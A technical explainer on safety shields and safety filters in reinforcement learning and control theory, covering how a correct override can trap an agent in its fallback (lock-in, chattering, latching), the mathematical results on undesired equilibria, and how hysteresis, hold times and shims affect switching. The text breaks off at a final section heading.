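# Safety shields in reinforcement learning: how an override can trap an agent in its fallback behaviour, and what hysteresis, hold times and shims do about it

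## What a shield does and what it means for an agent to be stuck in its fallback

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each time step the software, called an agent, observes the state of its environment (a delivery drone might observe its position) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which is higher when the task is going well. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. This process does not rule out dangerous actions. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and a penalty for crashing discourages crashes without making them impossible.

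A safety shield is a runtime layer that blocks or replaces the policy's action when it classifies that action as unsafe. Control engineers use a very similar device, often called a safety filter. The fallback is the action or controller that takes over from the policy, such as braking, landing or holding still. A shield can work as designed and keep the agent safe but still prevent it from making progress on its task, because the fallback may leave the system in the situation that triggers the shield.

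### Before the policy or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield, and these remain the main ones. In pre-shielding, the shield removes the unsafe actions and the policy chooses from what is left. In post-shielding, the policy chooses first, and the shield replaces its choice with a safe action only if it is unsafe. Post-shielding is easier to add because it works even with a finished policy that was trained without a shield in mind.

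In both arrangements, an algorithm works out in advance which actions are safe. The designer supplies a specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The algorithm starts with the states that violate the specification, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent did, until the set stops growing. Game theorists call the remaining states the winning region. An action counts as safe if, under the model, it is certain to keep the system in that region. A shielded car heading for a cliff therefore brakes well before the edge, because in the last few metres it could no longer stop in time.

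In the post-shielding rule that Alshiekh and colleagues give, the agent executes the policy's action *a* if *a* keeps the system in the winning region. Otherwise, it executes *a′*, some "arbitrary but fixed" action that does. The safety proof holds for any such *a′*, but the choice matters a great deal for the task. Suppose *a′* is "stand still" and nothing else in the scene moves. A policy that always picks the same action in the same state will keep picking the same unsafe action, and the shield will keep replacing it with standing still indefinitely.

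One improvement is to have the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the highest-ranked safe action and makes its own choice only if the whole list is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielded learners in a simulated grid of 15 by 9 squares with another agent circling the middle. The only one to reach the optimal path ranked three actions and was not penalised when the shield corrected it. Learners that submitted a single action, or that were penalised, ended up with worse routes.

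Shields also complicate how rewards are assigned during training, because the action that earned the reward may not be the one the policy chose. The learner can punish the rejected action, or it can give that action whatever reward the substitute earned. Under the second rule, the policy never has to learn to avoid unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Under either rule, the shield has to stay on after training ends. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, instead recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose.

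### Switching controllers and making small corrections

The idea of using a simple, trusted component to guard a complicated one predates shielded reinforcement learning. In 2001 Lui Sha published a paper on what became known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other. An advanced controller normally runs the system, while a simpler baseline controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by. A decision module checks safety and switches between them (*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides). The slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software pairs a sophisticated new primary controller with an older secondary one based on the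 747's.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the decision module can work. At each step, the module computes the state that the advanced controller's command would lead to. If the baseline can keep the system safe indefinitely from that state, the module allows the command; otherwise, the baseline takes over. If the system is too complicated for anyone to write down the full set of such states, the module can instead simulate the baseline from the candidate state and check that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a car at rest.

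The alternative is to change the policy's command as little as possible. Control engineers call one common version an active set invariance filter. It chooses the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖², where *u*<sub>des</sub> is the policy's command, subject to a constraint that keeps the system in its safe set. The constraint is loose far from the set's boundary and tightens near it.

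Hobbs and colleagues compared Simplex with the filter by simulating a car driving straight at a wall, with a primary controller that commanded full acceleration throughout. With maximum braking set to one unit, a car at distance *d* and speed *v* can stop in time if *v*² is no more than 2*d*. The Simplex version switched from full acceleration to full braking at that limit, while the filter reduced acceleration gradually and kept a slightly larger safety margin.

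Abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. The smooth filter avoids this but needs more computation. A smooth correction can still leave the car stuck, because if moving forward is forbidden, the nearest permitted command may be to stay put. Mathematicians have proved that correct filters can trap a system in this way.

What the fallback is for seems to me to matter at least as much as how control reaches it.

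Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which only get the system out of danger and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the job and do it less well. If the advanced controller never regains control, a reversionary fallback can still finish the task, but a fallback that only brakes can't.

### What the guarantee covers

A shield guarantees safety relative to its model. It can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, it cannot ensure that a vision system has correctly identified the object ahead. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. If the system is ever outside the winning region, no action counts as safe, so the designer has to specify in advance what happens then.

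The guarantee is weaker still when the model includes chance. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of disaster within a set number of steps afterwards is at most some threshold ε. This assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, which it may not. In the review's example, the threshold is 0.1 over four steps. Any policy that takes the risky action at most once stays within the threshold, but the shield permits that action at every step, so a shielded policy can take it repeatedly and exceed the threshold.

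None of this guarantees that the agent will finish its task. In the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, the statement that the shield "cannot deadlock" means only that the shield always has at least one safe action to offer. A robot that can safely stand still forever meets that condition. Under their other property, minimum interference, the shield forbids an action only if the model allows it to lead to a violation, but this can still rule out every route to the goal.

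A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a finite record is enough to prove a violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it, because the drone might still arrive later. Adding a deadline, as in "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", turns it into a safety property, which a designer can put in the specification if the model leaves the agent some way to guarantee arrival. Without a deadline, a shield can at least keep the agent out of states from which arrival is impossible, such as one with an empty battery. This guarantees arrival only under extra assumptions, for instance that the agent keeps exploring and will eventually try every permitted action. Otherwise the shield has to force progress itself, and it is hard to decide when, because the agent might have arrived unaided a moment later.

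But a shield does not always leave an agent stuck. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and a simulated water tank, and in every test the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The review's drone experiments show a milder drawback. With ε at zero, the drone learned to fly around a building and earned less reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more than it did with either no shield or the strictest one. These tests were favourable to shields because the simulated worlds were small and the 2017 grid-world shields came from an exact model of the environment.

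### Four ways for a robot to stop

Imagine a hospital robot taking clean linen down a corridor. Its shield applies the brakes whenever anything is within a metre of its front bumper.

When a nurse steps out of a doorway, the robot brakes, and the policy resumes once the nurse has walked on. This intervention is justified because the danger was real and the stop ended when the danger did. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turning F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That fallback moves the aircraft away from the hazard, whereas braking only stops the robot, which then depends on the nurse leaving.

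Now the nurse walks just ahead of the robot, at almost exactly one metre. Small changes in pace and sensor noise push the distance reading back and forth across the one-metre threshold, so the robot brakes and releases several times a second. This rapid switching between policy and fallback near a threshold is called chattering. It wears the brakes and jolts the linen, but the robot may well still reach the ward.

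Next, someone leaves a trolley in the corridor, with room to pass on one side. The robot stops a metre short. The policy still chooses "forward", the shield still brakes, and the trolley stays where it is. This is lock-in, in which the fallback keeps the system where the shield continues to intervene and the task makes no progress. Lock-in can also involve movement. If the fallback reversed half a metre and handed control back, the policy could drive forward and trip the shield again, repeating the cycle indefinitely. The repeated behaviour, whether standing still or moving back and forth, is the degenerate mode. The stop is a failure here because a safe way round exists. If the trolley had blocked the whole passage, waiting might have been right.

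Finally, the nurse steps out and walks away, but the robot stays put because its rules require a porter to press a reset button. In this case, called latching, the rule keeps the fallback in control until someone intervenes, even though the danger has gone and the policy might drive on without trouble. Designers often choose this deliberately, for example when a stop might indicate a broken sensor. Hobbs and colleagues use "latched" more broadly, for any system that holds its fallback until a release condition is met, even one as simple as a fixed time passing. The F-16 system is latched in their sense, although it releases itself once the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

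### Remedies and a measure

Some remedies change the rule for switching. The trip threshold is the value of the risk signal at which the shield takes control, and the release threshold is the value at which it gives control back. Hysteresis means setting them to different values. The robot might brake at one metre and release only at one and a half, so at 1.2 metres it could be braking or driving, depending on what it was doing before. A nurse hovering around the one-metre mark would no longer make it switch repeatedly between the two. Hysteresis doesn't help with the parked trolley, because the gap won't widen while the robot stands a metre away.

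A hold time sets a minimum or maximum on how long a mode lasts. A minimum hold, or dwell time, delays the next switch. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to reduce wear. Because water may enter at up to 2 litres a second during that time, the shield forbids opening the valve when the 100-litre tank holds more than 93 litres. A maximum hold forces a switch after a set time. It could get the linen robot out of a standstill, but if it hands control back to the same policy, the robot may brake again at once. If it also suspends the shield, the robot may hit the trolley.

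These rules give the shield a memory, which affects training. The argument that a shielded learner still converges on a good policy treats the shield and the environment as one system whose state the learner can see. If the learner can see the corridor but not the timer, the same observation can lead to different results, depending on the timer.

In engineering, a shim is a thin piece that makes two parts fit together. Here it is a thin layer between the policy, shield and actuator that changes actions or switching without retraining the policy. For the linen robot, a shim might detect three identical stops in a row and propose a sidestep, which the shield would then check like any other action.

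The simplest measure of how much a shield intervenes is the fallback share, the fraction of time steps on which the fallback is in control. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar measure, a count of the seconds or steps that a recovery manoeuvre is in control, and use it to compare how conservative different designs are. The fallback share cannot identify lock-in by itself and needs to be read alongside a measure of task progress. A robot in a crowded lobby might brake for most of the morning and still deliver everything, while one shuttling back and forth in front of a trolley might spend half its time under the policy's control and deliver nothing.

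Lock-in has no single name in the literature. Depending on the field, papers call it deadlock, an undesired equilibrium, latching, a local minimum or over-conservatism, and some of these terms also have other meanings. For example, a proof that a shield is free of deadlock may show only that the robot can always stay safely where it is, which does not rule out lock-in.

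## Proofs that a correct safety filter can still trap the system

A policy with a shield attached is, in effect, a new policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, formalise this by treating a shield as a function that takes any policy and returns the one that actually runs. Whether lock-in occurs then depends on where the combined policy leads. For small or idealised systems, we can derive this exactly, and in some of them the agent never reaches its goal even though the shield makes no mistakes.

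### When control never returns to the policy

Take a system in which action *a* in state *s* always leads to the same next state, *F*(*s*, *a*). Let β be the fallback, and let *D* be the set of states in which the shield overrides the policy. Suppose *D* has a non-empty subset *K* such that

*F*(*s*, β(*s*)) ∈ *K* for every *s* in *K*.

The fallback maps *K* into itself, and *K* lies inside *D*, where the shield overrides the policy. Once the system enters *K*, the fallback keeps it there at every later step, so the policy never regains control. For the linen robot in front of the parked trolley, *K* is the single state "stopped a metre short", and braking keeps the robot there.

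This invariance condition amounts to lock-in only if the task can't be finished inside *K*. A reversionary fallback, which continues the task, could satisfy the condition and still deliver the linen.

If other things in the environment move, the condition has to hold for every way they might move, so it fails if, for example, a nurse might walk away. If there is at least a 1% chance at each step that something moves the system out of *K*, the chance that it is still there after 500 steps is at most 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, so the robot is delayed rather than permanently trapped. The state must also include any timer in the shield, since a timer running out can change what the shield does next.

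*D* depends on the policy as well as the shield. A policy that proposed steering round the trolley would not trigger the override, so the same shield would not trap the agent. If the policy picks actions at random, *D* should include only the states where the shield rejects every action the policy might pick.

### When the policy and the fallback undo each other's moves

Control can also return to the policy repeatedly without the agent making progress. Suppose grid cell A is immediately to the left of cell B, with a pit to the right of B and the goal beyond the pit. A safe detour to the goal starts by going up from A, but the policy picks "right" in both cells. The shield allows this in A, because it only leads to B. In B, "right" leads into the pit, so the shield substitutes its fallback, "left". The agent alternates between A and B forever.

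The shield overrides only in B, so *D* = {B}, and the fallback immediately takes the agent out of *D*. The invariance condition therefore fails, but the agent is still stuck. A combined map *G*, which applies the fallback in *D* and the policy everywhere else, covers this case. Any set of states that *G* maps into itself and that doesn't contain the goal is a trap. Here {A, B} is such a set.

In a deterministic world with *N* states, a run that hasn't reached the goal within *N* steps must have revisited a state, so it will repeat the same loop forever. A designer with an exact model can therefore find all the traps by following *G* from each starting state until the run reaches the goal or revisits a state.

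If the fallback in B were "stay" instead of "left", the fallback share after arrival in B would be 100% instead of 50%, and the agent would make no progress in either case. A little randomness in A would help more. If the policy chose "up" there one time in ten, the agent would leave after an average of nine wasted round trips, or 18 steps. Randomness in B wouldn't help if the only alternative there were "left".

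### The disc in the way

For systems that move continuously, engineers often build the filter from a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter requires that *h* never fall too fast:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(*h*) = 10*h*. Far from the edge, *h* may drop quickly. At the edge it may not drop at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. For *h* to qualify as a control barrier function, some command must satisfy the inequality at every safe state. Among the commands that do, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's, as in the car example of Hobbs and colleagues.

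Suppose a robot moves on a plane with velocity equal to its command, *x*′ = *u*. Its goal is the origin, and its desired command is *u*<sub>des</sub> = −*x*, which points straight at the goal. A disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 3) is in the way, and the robot starts directly above it at (0, 5). A suitable barrier function is *h*(*x*) = ‖*x* − (0, 3)‖² − 1.

With α(*h*) = 10*h*, the filter initially allows a downward speed of up to 7.5. The policy commands 5, so the filter doesn't intervene. At a height of about 4.55, the limit drops below 5 and the filter starts to slow the robot. From there *h* shrinks in proportion to e<sup>−10*t*</sup>, and the robot creeps towards (0, 4), the top of the disc.

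At (0, 4) the desired command is (0, −4), and the constraint forbids any downward motion. Standing still, (0, 0), is at distance 4 from the desired command. A sidestep such as (1, 0) would be equally safe, but its distance is √17, or about 4.12. The filter makes the smallest correction, so the robot stops. This point is an undesired equilibrium, a resting point other than the goal that the filter created.

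What if something nudges the robot sideways? Suppose it now sits on the edge of the disc at an angle θ from the top, at the point (sin θ, 3 + cos θ). The filter removes the part of the desired velocity that points into the disc and leaves the part that runs along the edge. That part works out as 3 sin θ, so

θ′ = 3 sin θ.

At θ = 0 the robot doesn't move. If θ starts slightly to either side of 0, it grows roughly like e<sup>3*t*</sup>. From θ = 0.01 the robot takes about 1.9 units of time to slide round to (0.94, 2.67), where the straight line to the goal just touches the disc. There the filter stops intervening and the robot drives to the goal. A starting angle ten times smaller would add less than 0.8 units of time.

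An equilibrium that attracts the system along one direction and repels it along another is called a saddle, and even a small disturbance can push the system away from it. Here the robot gets stuck only if it starts exactly on the vertical line above the disc. A randomly chosen start misses that line with probability 1, and sensor noise would push a real robot off it. But a noise-free simulation that starts the robot on the line could show a standstill that would hardly ever happen in practice.

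### When noise does not free the robot

A small change to the policy makes the trap much worse. Let the desired command be (−6*x*<sub>1</sub>, −*x*<sub>2</sub>), so that the robot corrects sideways errors six times as hard as vertical ones. Without the disc, it would still reach the origin from anywhere. With the disc, the motion along the edge becomes

θ′ = sin θ (3 − 5 cos θ).

Near the top this is about −2θ, so the point (0, 4) is now asymptotically stable, meaning the robot returns to it after any small disturbance. Two saddles have also appeared, at (0.8, 3.6) and (−0.8, 3.6). To escape along the edge, the robot must move more than 53 degrees around the disc, and ordinary sensor noise won't carry it that far.

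This happens because the policy prioritises lining up with the goal over getting closer to it. The curve of the disc leads the robot outwards, and the strong sideways correction brings it back.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved that such stable traps exist in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Their controller has no separate policy. It uses a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that some command can always reduce. At each moment, it computes a small command that satisfies the barrier constraint and, as far as possible, reduces this measure. The controller can relax the second requirement, at a penalty, but not the first, so it allows less progress toward the goal when the two conflict.

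Their simulations used the same gains, 6 and 1, with a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). Even a run starting at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the origin. They derived a test that compares the curvature of the obstacle's edge with that of a contour of the distance measure, at the point where the two touch. Roughly, the resting point is stable if the contour bends more sharply than the edge.

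Reis and Aguiar (2024) point out in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that these resting points can be arbitrarily close to the unsafe set, so a deadlocked system may be very close to failure. Designers may then respond with very conservative safety margins.

### How common the traps are

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of these traps. It assumes an exact model, no limit on the size of commands, and a desired controller that would bring the system to the goal from every starting point without the filter. The goal must lie strictly inside the safe set, and at every safe state some command must satisfy the barrier constraint with room to spare. These assumptions are generous for a learned policy, which rarely comes with a proof that it reaches the goal from everywhere.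 Because the paper's controller would reach the goal on its own, the traps in the examples come from its interaction with the filter.

Under these assumptions, an undesired equilibrium can occur only at points on the edge of the safe set where the filter's correction completely cancels the desired motion. For a robot with *x*′ = *u* and equal weight on every direction of correction, this happens exactly where the desired velocity points into the obstacle at right angles to its edge.

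The location and stability of these points don't depend on α, which only changes how fast the system approaches the edge. Replacing *h* with another valid barrier function for the same safe set doesn't move them either. Making the filter gentler or more aggressive therefore won't help a robot stuck at (0, 4). Whether and where the system gets stuck depends on the desired controller, the shape of the obstacle and, if the system has several inputs, how the filter weighs corrections to each.

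If there is one bounded obstacle on a plane and every undesired equilibrium is either a saddle or stable, there is exactly one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. The equal-gains robot has one saddle, and the robot with gains of 6 and 1 has two saddles and a stable point. If the safe set on the plane is instead bounded and connected, like the floor of a closed room without pillars, there are as many saddles as stable points, so the total is even and can be zero.

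The number for a single obstacle can't be zero, because Daniel Koditschek proved in 1987 that no continuous rule based on position alone can steer a system safely round a bounded obstacle to the goal from every starting point. Some starting points lead round the left and others round the right, and a continuous rule leaves some in between that lead neither way. The theorem doesn't cover a controller that picks a side and remembers it, because its command also depends on the remembered side.

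For a disc, Mestres and colleagues give an explicit test for when the single saddle turns into two saddles and a stable trap. The robot follows *x*′ = *u*, with a forward gain along the line from the goal to the disc's centre and a sideways gain at right angles to it. If the disc has radius *r* and its centre is at distance *d* from the goal, the trap is stable when the sideways gain is more than 1 + *d*/*r* times the forward gain. For the disc at (0, 3) with radius 1, this threshold is 4. The goal has to be outside the disc, so *d* is larger than *r* and the threshold is always above 2, which means a mild imbalance between the gains does not create a stable trap.

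A safety filter can trap a robot even in a round room with no obstacles. Suppose the room has radius √10 and is centred at (0, 2), and the desired controller would take the robot to the origin along a curved path that passes outside the walls. At (3, 3) on the wall, the desired velocity is (9, 3), which points directly outwards, so the robot stops there. This point is stable, so small disturbances don't free the robot.

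Another example has a dented obstacle, shaped roughly like a peanut, across the robot's path. A robot that comes down into the dent stops at the dent's lowest point, and this trap is stable for every pair of positive gains, including equal ones. In a further example, with a hook-shaped obstacle and a system with only one input, Mestres and colleagues found a stable trap at (3.157, 7.619) for every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. They leave open whether a nonlinear controller could avoid it.

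### Traps that keep moving

A robot in lock-in can keep moving. On a plane, a sufficiently steep α rules out limit cycles, closed loops that the system travels round forever, but in three dimensions they can occur for any α. Mestres and colleagues construct one around a sphere of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The desired motion spirals in towards the goal at the origin, but the sphere is in the way, and the filter holds the system on a circle of radius about 0.92 on the sphere's far side. The filter intervenes at every point of the circle, so the circle satisfies the invariance condition and the system has a fallback share of 100%.

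If the obstacle is an endless wall, the filtered system may also slide along it, further and further from the goal. If the obstacle is bounded, then for starts in any bounded region, a steep enough α prevents the system from moving off to infinity.

*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) analyses a linear system with one flat wall. While the filter is intervening, a single matrix describes the motion, and its eigenvalues give the rates at which deviations grow or shrink. If any eigenvalue is real and positive, deviations in some direction grow steadily, and some runs slide along the wall without limit. If the matrix is invertible and has an odd number of positive real eigenvalues, there is also an undesired equilibrium.

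In a system with a single input, a positive eigenvalue remains regardless of the desired controller's gain, the steepness of α or the weighting of corrections. To remove it, the designer would have to change the constraint or the machine.

If every real part is negative and the product of this matrix and the one for the unfiltered motion has no negative real eigenvalues, every run converges to the goal exponentially fast. With several inputs, a designer can search for a controller that meets both conditions by solving a pair of matrix inequalities, a routine numerical task. A standard controller design passed this test on a linear model of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet, with roll rate capped at 0.4 radians per second. The case of growing oscillations, which correspond to complex eigenvalues, remains undecided. In one simulated example the system always reached the goal, and in another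 it didn't.

Robots can also trap one another, because each is an obstacle to the others. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines deadlock as a state in which every robot's velocity and command are zero and none has cleared the unsafe region. Two robots that took turns advancing and backing off forever would not meet this definition, even though they would make no more progress than the agent shuttling between A and B.

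### Ways to remove the traps, and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to choose a safe set that suits the controller. If the edge of the safe set is a contour of a Lyapunov function for the desired controller, the controller never drives the system out of the set, so the filter never intervenes and every run reaches the goal. This is of little use when the obstacle is a trolley, because the designer can't choose its shape.

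Choosing the controller to suit the obstacle is more practical. For a linear system on a plane with two independent inputs and a round or elliptical obstacle, the 2025 analysis shows that there is always a linear controller that leaves only one undesired equilibrium, a saddle. If α is also steep enough to rule out limit cycles, the system reaches the goal from almost every starting point. The eigenvalues, which determine how fast the system settles, aren't enough to identify a good controller, because two controllers with the same eigenvalues can differ in whether they have a stable trap. If the system has only one input, a round obstacle that satisfies the barrier condition always gives a single saddle.

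Reis and colleagues proposed rotating the distance measure as the robot approaches the obstacle. The robot can get trapped only where the direction of progress and the direction out of the obstacle line up, so they added a constraint that prevents this near the edge. In their simulations, the runs that had ended at the trap now reached the origin. Their theorem assumes that the inputs can push the system in every direction, that the barrier function is convex, and that the distance measure changes when rotated. The last assumption excludes straight-line distance and therefore the equal-gains robot. The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe and has no resting points on the edge, but not that it reaches the origin.

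*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) finds all the equilibria of the same kind of controller for a broad class of systems and modifies the optimisation. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames note that the modified design is proven to converge only when the system starts near the goal, and that its progress constraint introduces different undesired equilibria.

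Reis and Aguiar aim to remove stable traps but accept saddles. They call a distance measure compatible with a set of barriers if the combined controller has no stable resting point except the goal. For quadratic functions, they show how to compute a compatible measure from an incompatible one, and their controller reshapes the measure while the system runs. The method handles several obstacles if they don't overlap. The system must either be linear, or move only when commanded and be able to move in every direction.

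They also review an approach that perturbs the filter's constraints when it detects a deadlock. This resolves some deadlocks, but if the robot is already on the edge of the safe set, changing the constraints can let it leave the set. Adding a sideways term to the desired command avoids that problem because the filter still checks the resulting command.

I find the saddle results fairly reassuring for small, smooth obstacles. But they don't extend to cluttered rooms, dented obstacles or learned policies of unknown shape, which is where most shielded reinforcement learning would have to work.

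### Why a safety specification permits endless waiting

In control theory, safety means that the system never leaves a given set, and liveness means that it eventually converges to the goal. Reis and Aguiar trace both ideas to research on the correctness of computer programs. A proof about a barrier function establishes only safety, so a stable trap on the edge of a disc doesn't contradict the proof.

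The same gap exists for shields that work with discrete actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "bad prefix" for a finite record that proves a safety violation. The run A, B, A, B has no bad prefix for avoiding the pit. It has none for reaching the goal either, because the agent could still take the detour the next time it visits A.

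Heck and colleagues call a shield maximally permissive if it never alters a policy that is already safe. Classical shields, which tolerate no risk, have this property. Where standing still is harmless, such a shield must allow a policy of only standing still. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tolerates a set probability of violation and has the agent divide a risk budget, but it also allows every safe policy, and harmless waiting uses none of the budget.

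A lemma by Heck and colleagues shows that no shield can block the policy that waits forever while leaving alone every policy that eventually goes. A shield decides on the basis of what has happened so far. After any number of waits, the policy that waits forever has the same history as a policy "wait *n* steps, then go" where *n* is larger than that number. If the shield leaves those policies unchanged for every whole number *n*, it can never stop the one that waits forever. A deadline lets the shield stop it, but the shield then has to interfere with some policy that would have arrived later.

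Maximal permissiveness also doesn't limit what the fallback does after a justified override. The shield in the two-cell grid could be maximally permissive, since it blocks only the move into the pit, but its choice of "left" still completes the loop. The definition of safety explains why a shield may let an agent wait, but not the separate fault of forcing it to wait. During training, a reward for reaching the goal can discourage a policy from choosing to wait, and some shields enforce progress directly.

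## What hysteresis and hold times can and cannot guarantee

Hysteresis and hold times determine when control passes between the policy and the fallback, but not what either does once it has control. They are often enough to stop rapid switching, and control theorists can calculate how wide a gap or how long a hold a system needs. They do much less to prevent lock-in, and a badly placed release threshold can cause it.

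### The two-threshold rule in numbers

Let *T* be a risk signal that rises with danger. At each step, a shield with hysteresis applies this rule:

- if *T* is at or above the trip threshold, the fallback takes control;
- if *T* is below the release threshold, the policy takes control;
- if *T* is in between, whichever had control keeps it.

The gap between the two thresholds is called the band.

In this simplified, invented example, a machine warms up as it works. At each step its temperature *T* moves 20% of the way to a resting temperature *E*, so the next value is 0.8*T* + 0.2*E*. *E* is 90 when the policy runs the machine hard and 74 when the fallback lets it idle. Temperatures above 85 damage the machine, and the shield trips at 80. A policy step from just under 80 leads to just under 82, so the shield always trips before the machine is damaged.

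Suppose first that the release threshold is also 80, so there is no band. A policy step raises the temperature from 79.0 to 81.2. One fallback step lowers it to 79.8, and the next policy step raises it to 81.8. Two fallback steps then return it to 79.0, and the cycle repeats. The shield chatters, and the policy never runs for more than one step in a row.

Lowering the release threshold to 76 makes the machine settle into a cycle of two policy steps, from 75.8 to 78.7 to 80.9, followed by six fallback steps. It switches twice every eight steps instead of four times every five, but the policy controls the machine only 25% of the time, down from 40%.

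If the release threshold is 73, the policy never regains control after the first trip. Idling lowers the temperature towards 74 but no further, so the machine meets the invariance condition for lock-in. Hysteresis causes the lock-in here, since the same machine, policy and fallback kept cycling when the release threshold was 76. With a hysteresis band, the fallback only has to settle at or above the release threshold to stay in control for good, whereas without one it would have to settle at or above the trip threshold.

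### Fewer switches, more fallback

The table shows the cycle that the machine settles into for several pairs of thresholds.

| Trip at | Release below | Steps per cycle | Fallback share | Switches per 100 steps | Highest temperature in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 3 fallback, 2 policy | 60% | 80 | 81.8 |
| 80 | 76 | 6 fallback, 2 policy | 75% | 25 | 80.9 |
| 80 | 75 | 9 fallback, 2 policy | 82% | 18 | 80.3 |
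| 80 | 74.5 | 12 fallback, 2 policy | 86% | 14 | 80.0 |
| 80 | 73 | fallback only | 100% | 0 | settles at 74 |
| 83 | 79 | 4 fallback, 3 policy | 57% | 29 | 83.9 |

With the trip threshold fixed at 80, every reduction in switching raises the fallback share. Cooling slows down as the machine approaches 74, because each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance. Getting from a peak *T*<sub>max</sub> down to a release threshold *r* takes about

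ln[(*T*<sub>max</sub> − 74) / (*r* − 74)] / ln(1/0.8)

fallback steps, rounded up, and this number grows without limit as *r* approaches 74. The climb back takes two steps in each of these cycles, because the policy is heading for 90 and is still far from it.

There is also a direct link between the fallback share and the average temperature. Over a full cycle the temperature ends where it began, so the average of *E* must equal the average of *T*. If the fallback share is *s*, the average of *E* is 90 − 16*s*, which gives

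*s* = (90 − average *T*) / 16.

Each degree taken off the average temperature therefore adds 6.25 percentage points to the fallback share, whatever switching rule the shield uses.

A designer can widen the band upwards as well as downwards, as in the last row of the table. Compared with the rule with no band, tripping at 83 and releasing below 79 gives far fewer switches and a slightly smaller fallback share. It also reduces the safety margin, since the machine now peaks at 83.9 and a single late reaction could take it past 85. The designer therefore has to balance switches, fallback share and safety margin, and reducing switches increases the fallback share only when the safety margin can't shrink.

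Whether the band is useful depends on how much work is lost at each switch. If none were lost, the chattering rule would be better than the 76-degree rule, because it gives the policy 40% of the steps. But suppose the first policy step after every handover achieves nothing because the machine has to restart. The chattering rule then produces no useful steps, the 76-degree rule produces one useful step in eight, and the rule with thresholds of 83 and 79 produces two in seven.

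None of these rules fixes the underlying problem, which is that the policy drives the temperature towards 90 degrees when the shield trips at 80. A shim that capped the machine's output so that *E* = 79 would fix it, because a machine that started below 80 would never trip the shield. If useful work is proportional to *E* − 74 and restarts carry no penalty, the capped machine does 31% of the work of an unshielded one, compared with 25% under the 76-degree rule and 40% under the chattering rule.

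### The minimum time between switches

After a trip, the signal has to fall by at least the width of the band, *w*, before the policy gets control back, and after a release it has to rise by at least *w* before the next trip. If the signal can't change faster than *v* per unit of time, the band guarantees at least *w*/*v* between switches.

In the temperature example, the machine stays above 74 degrees once the cycle is running, so it warms by at most 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 degrees per step. Crossing the 4-degree band takes at least 4/3.2 = 1.25 steps, which rounds up to two, and the policy gets exactly two. On the way down, the temperature falls by at most 1.6 degrees per step, so crossing the band takes at least three steps. It actually takes six, because the bound assumes the fastest fall at every step, while the machine cools more and more slowly.

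Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove a version in which the width of the band can vary with the state. Their agent chooses between two controllers on the basis of a score. It switches to the first when the score reaches *h*, switches to the second when the score falls to −*h*, and otherwise changes nothing, so the band is 2*h* wide. If *h* is never smaller than *h*<sub>min</sub> and the score never changes faster than *M*, the time between switches is at least

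2*h*<sub>min</sub> / *M*.

A designer can widen the band where the score changes quickly. That can prevent unnecessary switches, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, which depends on the narrowest band and the fastest change anywhere in the region.

The theorem assumes that the score changes smoothly and that the system stays within a bounded region. Many shields break the first assumption. When a nurse steps out of a doorway, the linen robot's measured distance can drop from five metres to less than one between two readings. Because the signal jumps, no finite *M* exists and the band guarantees no minimum time.

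### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

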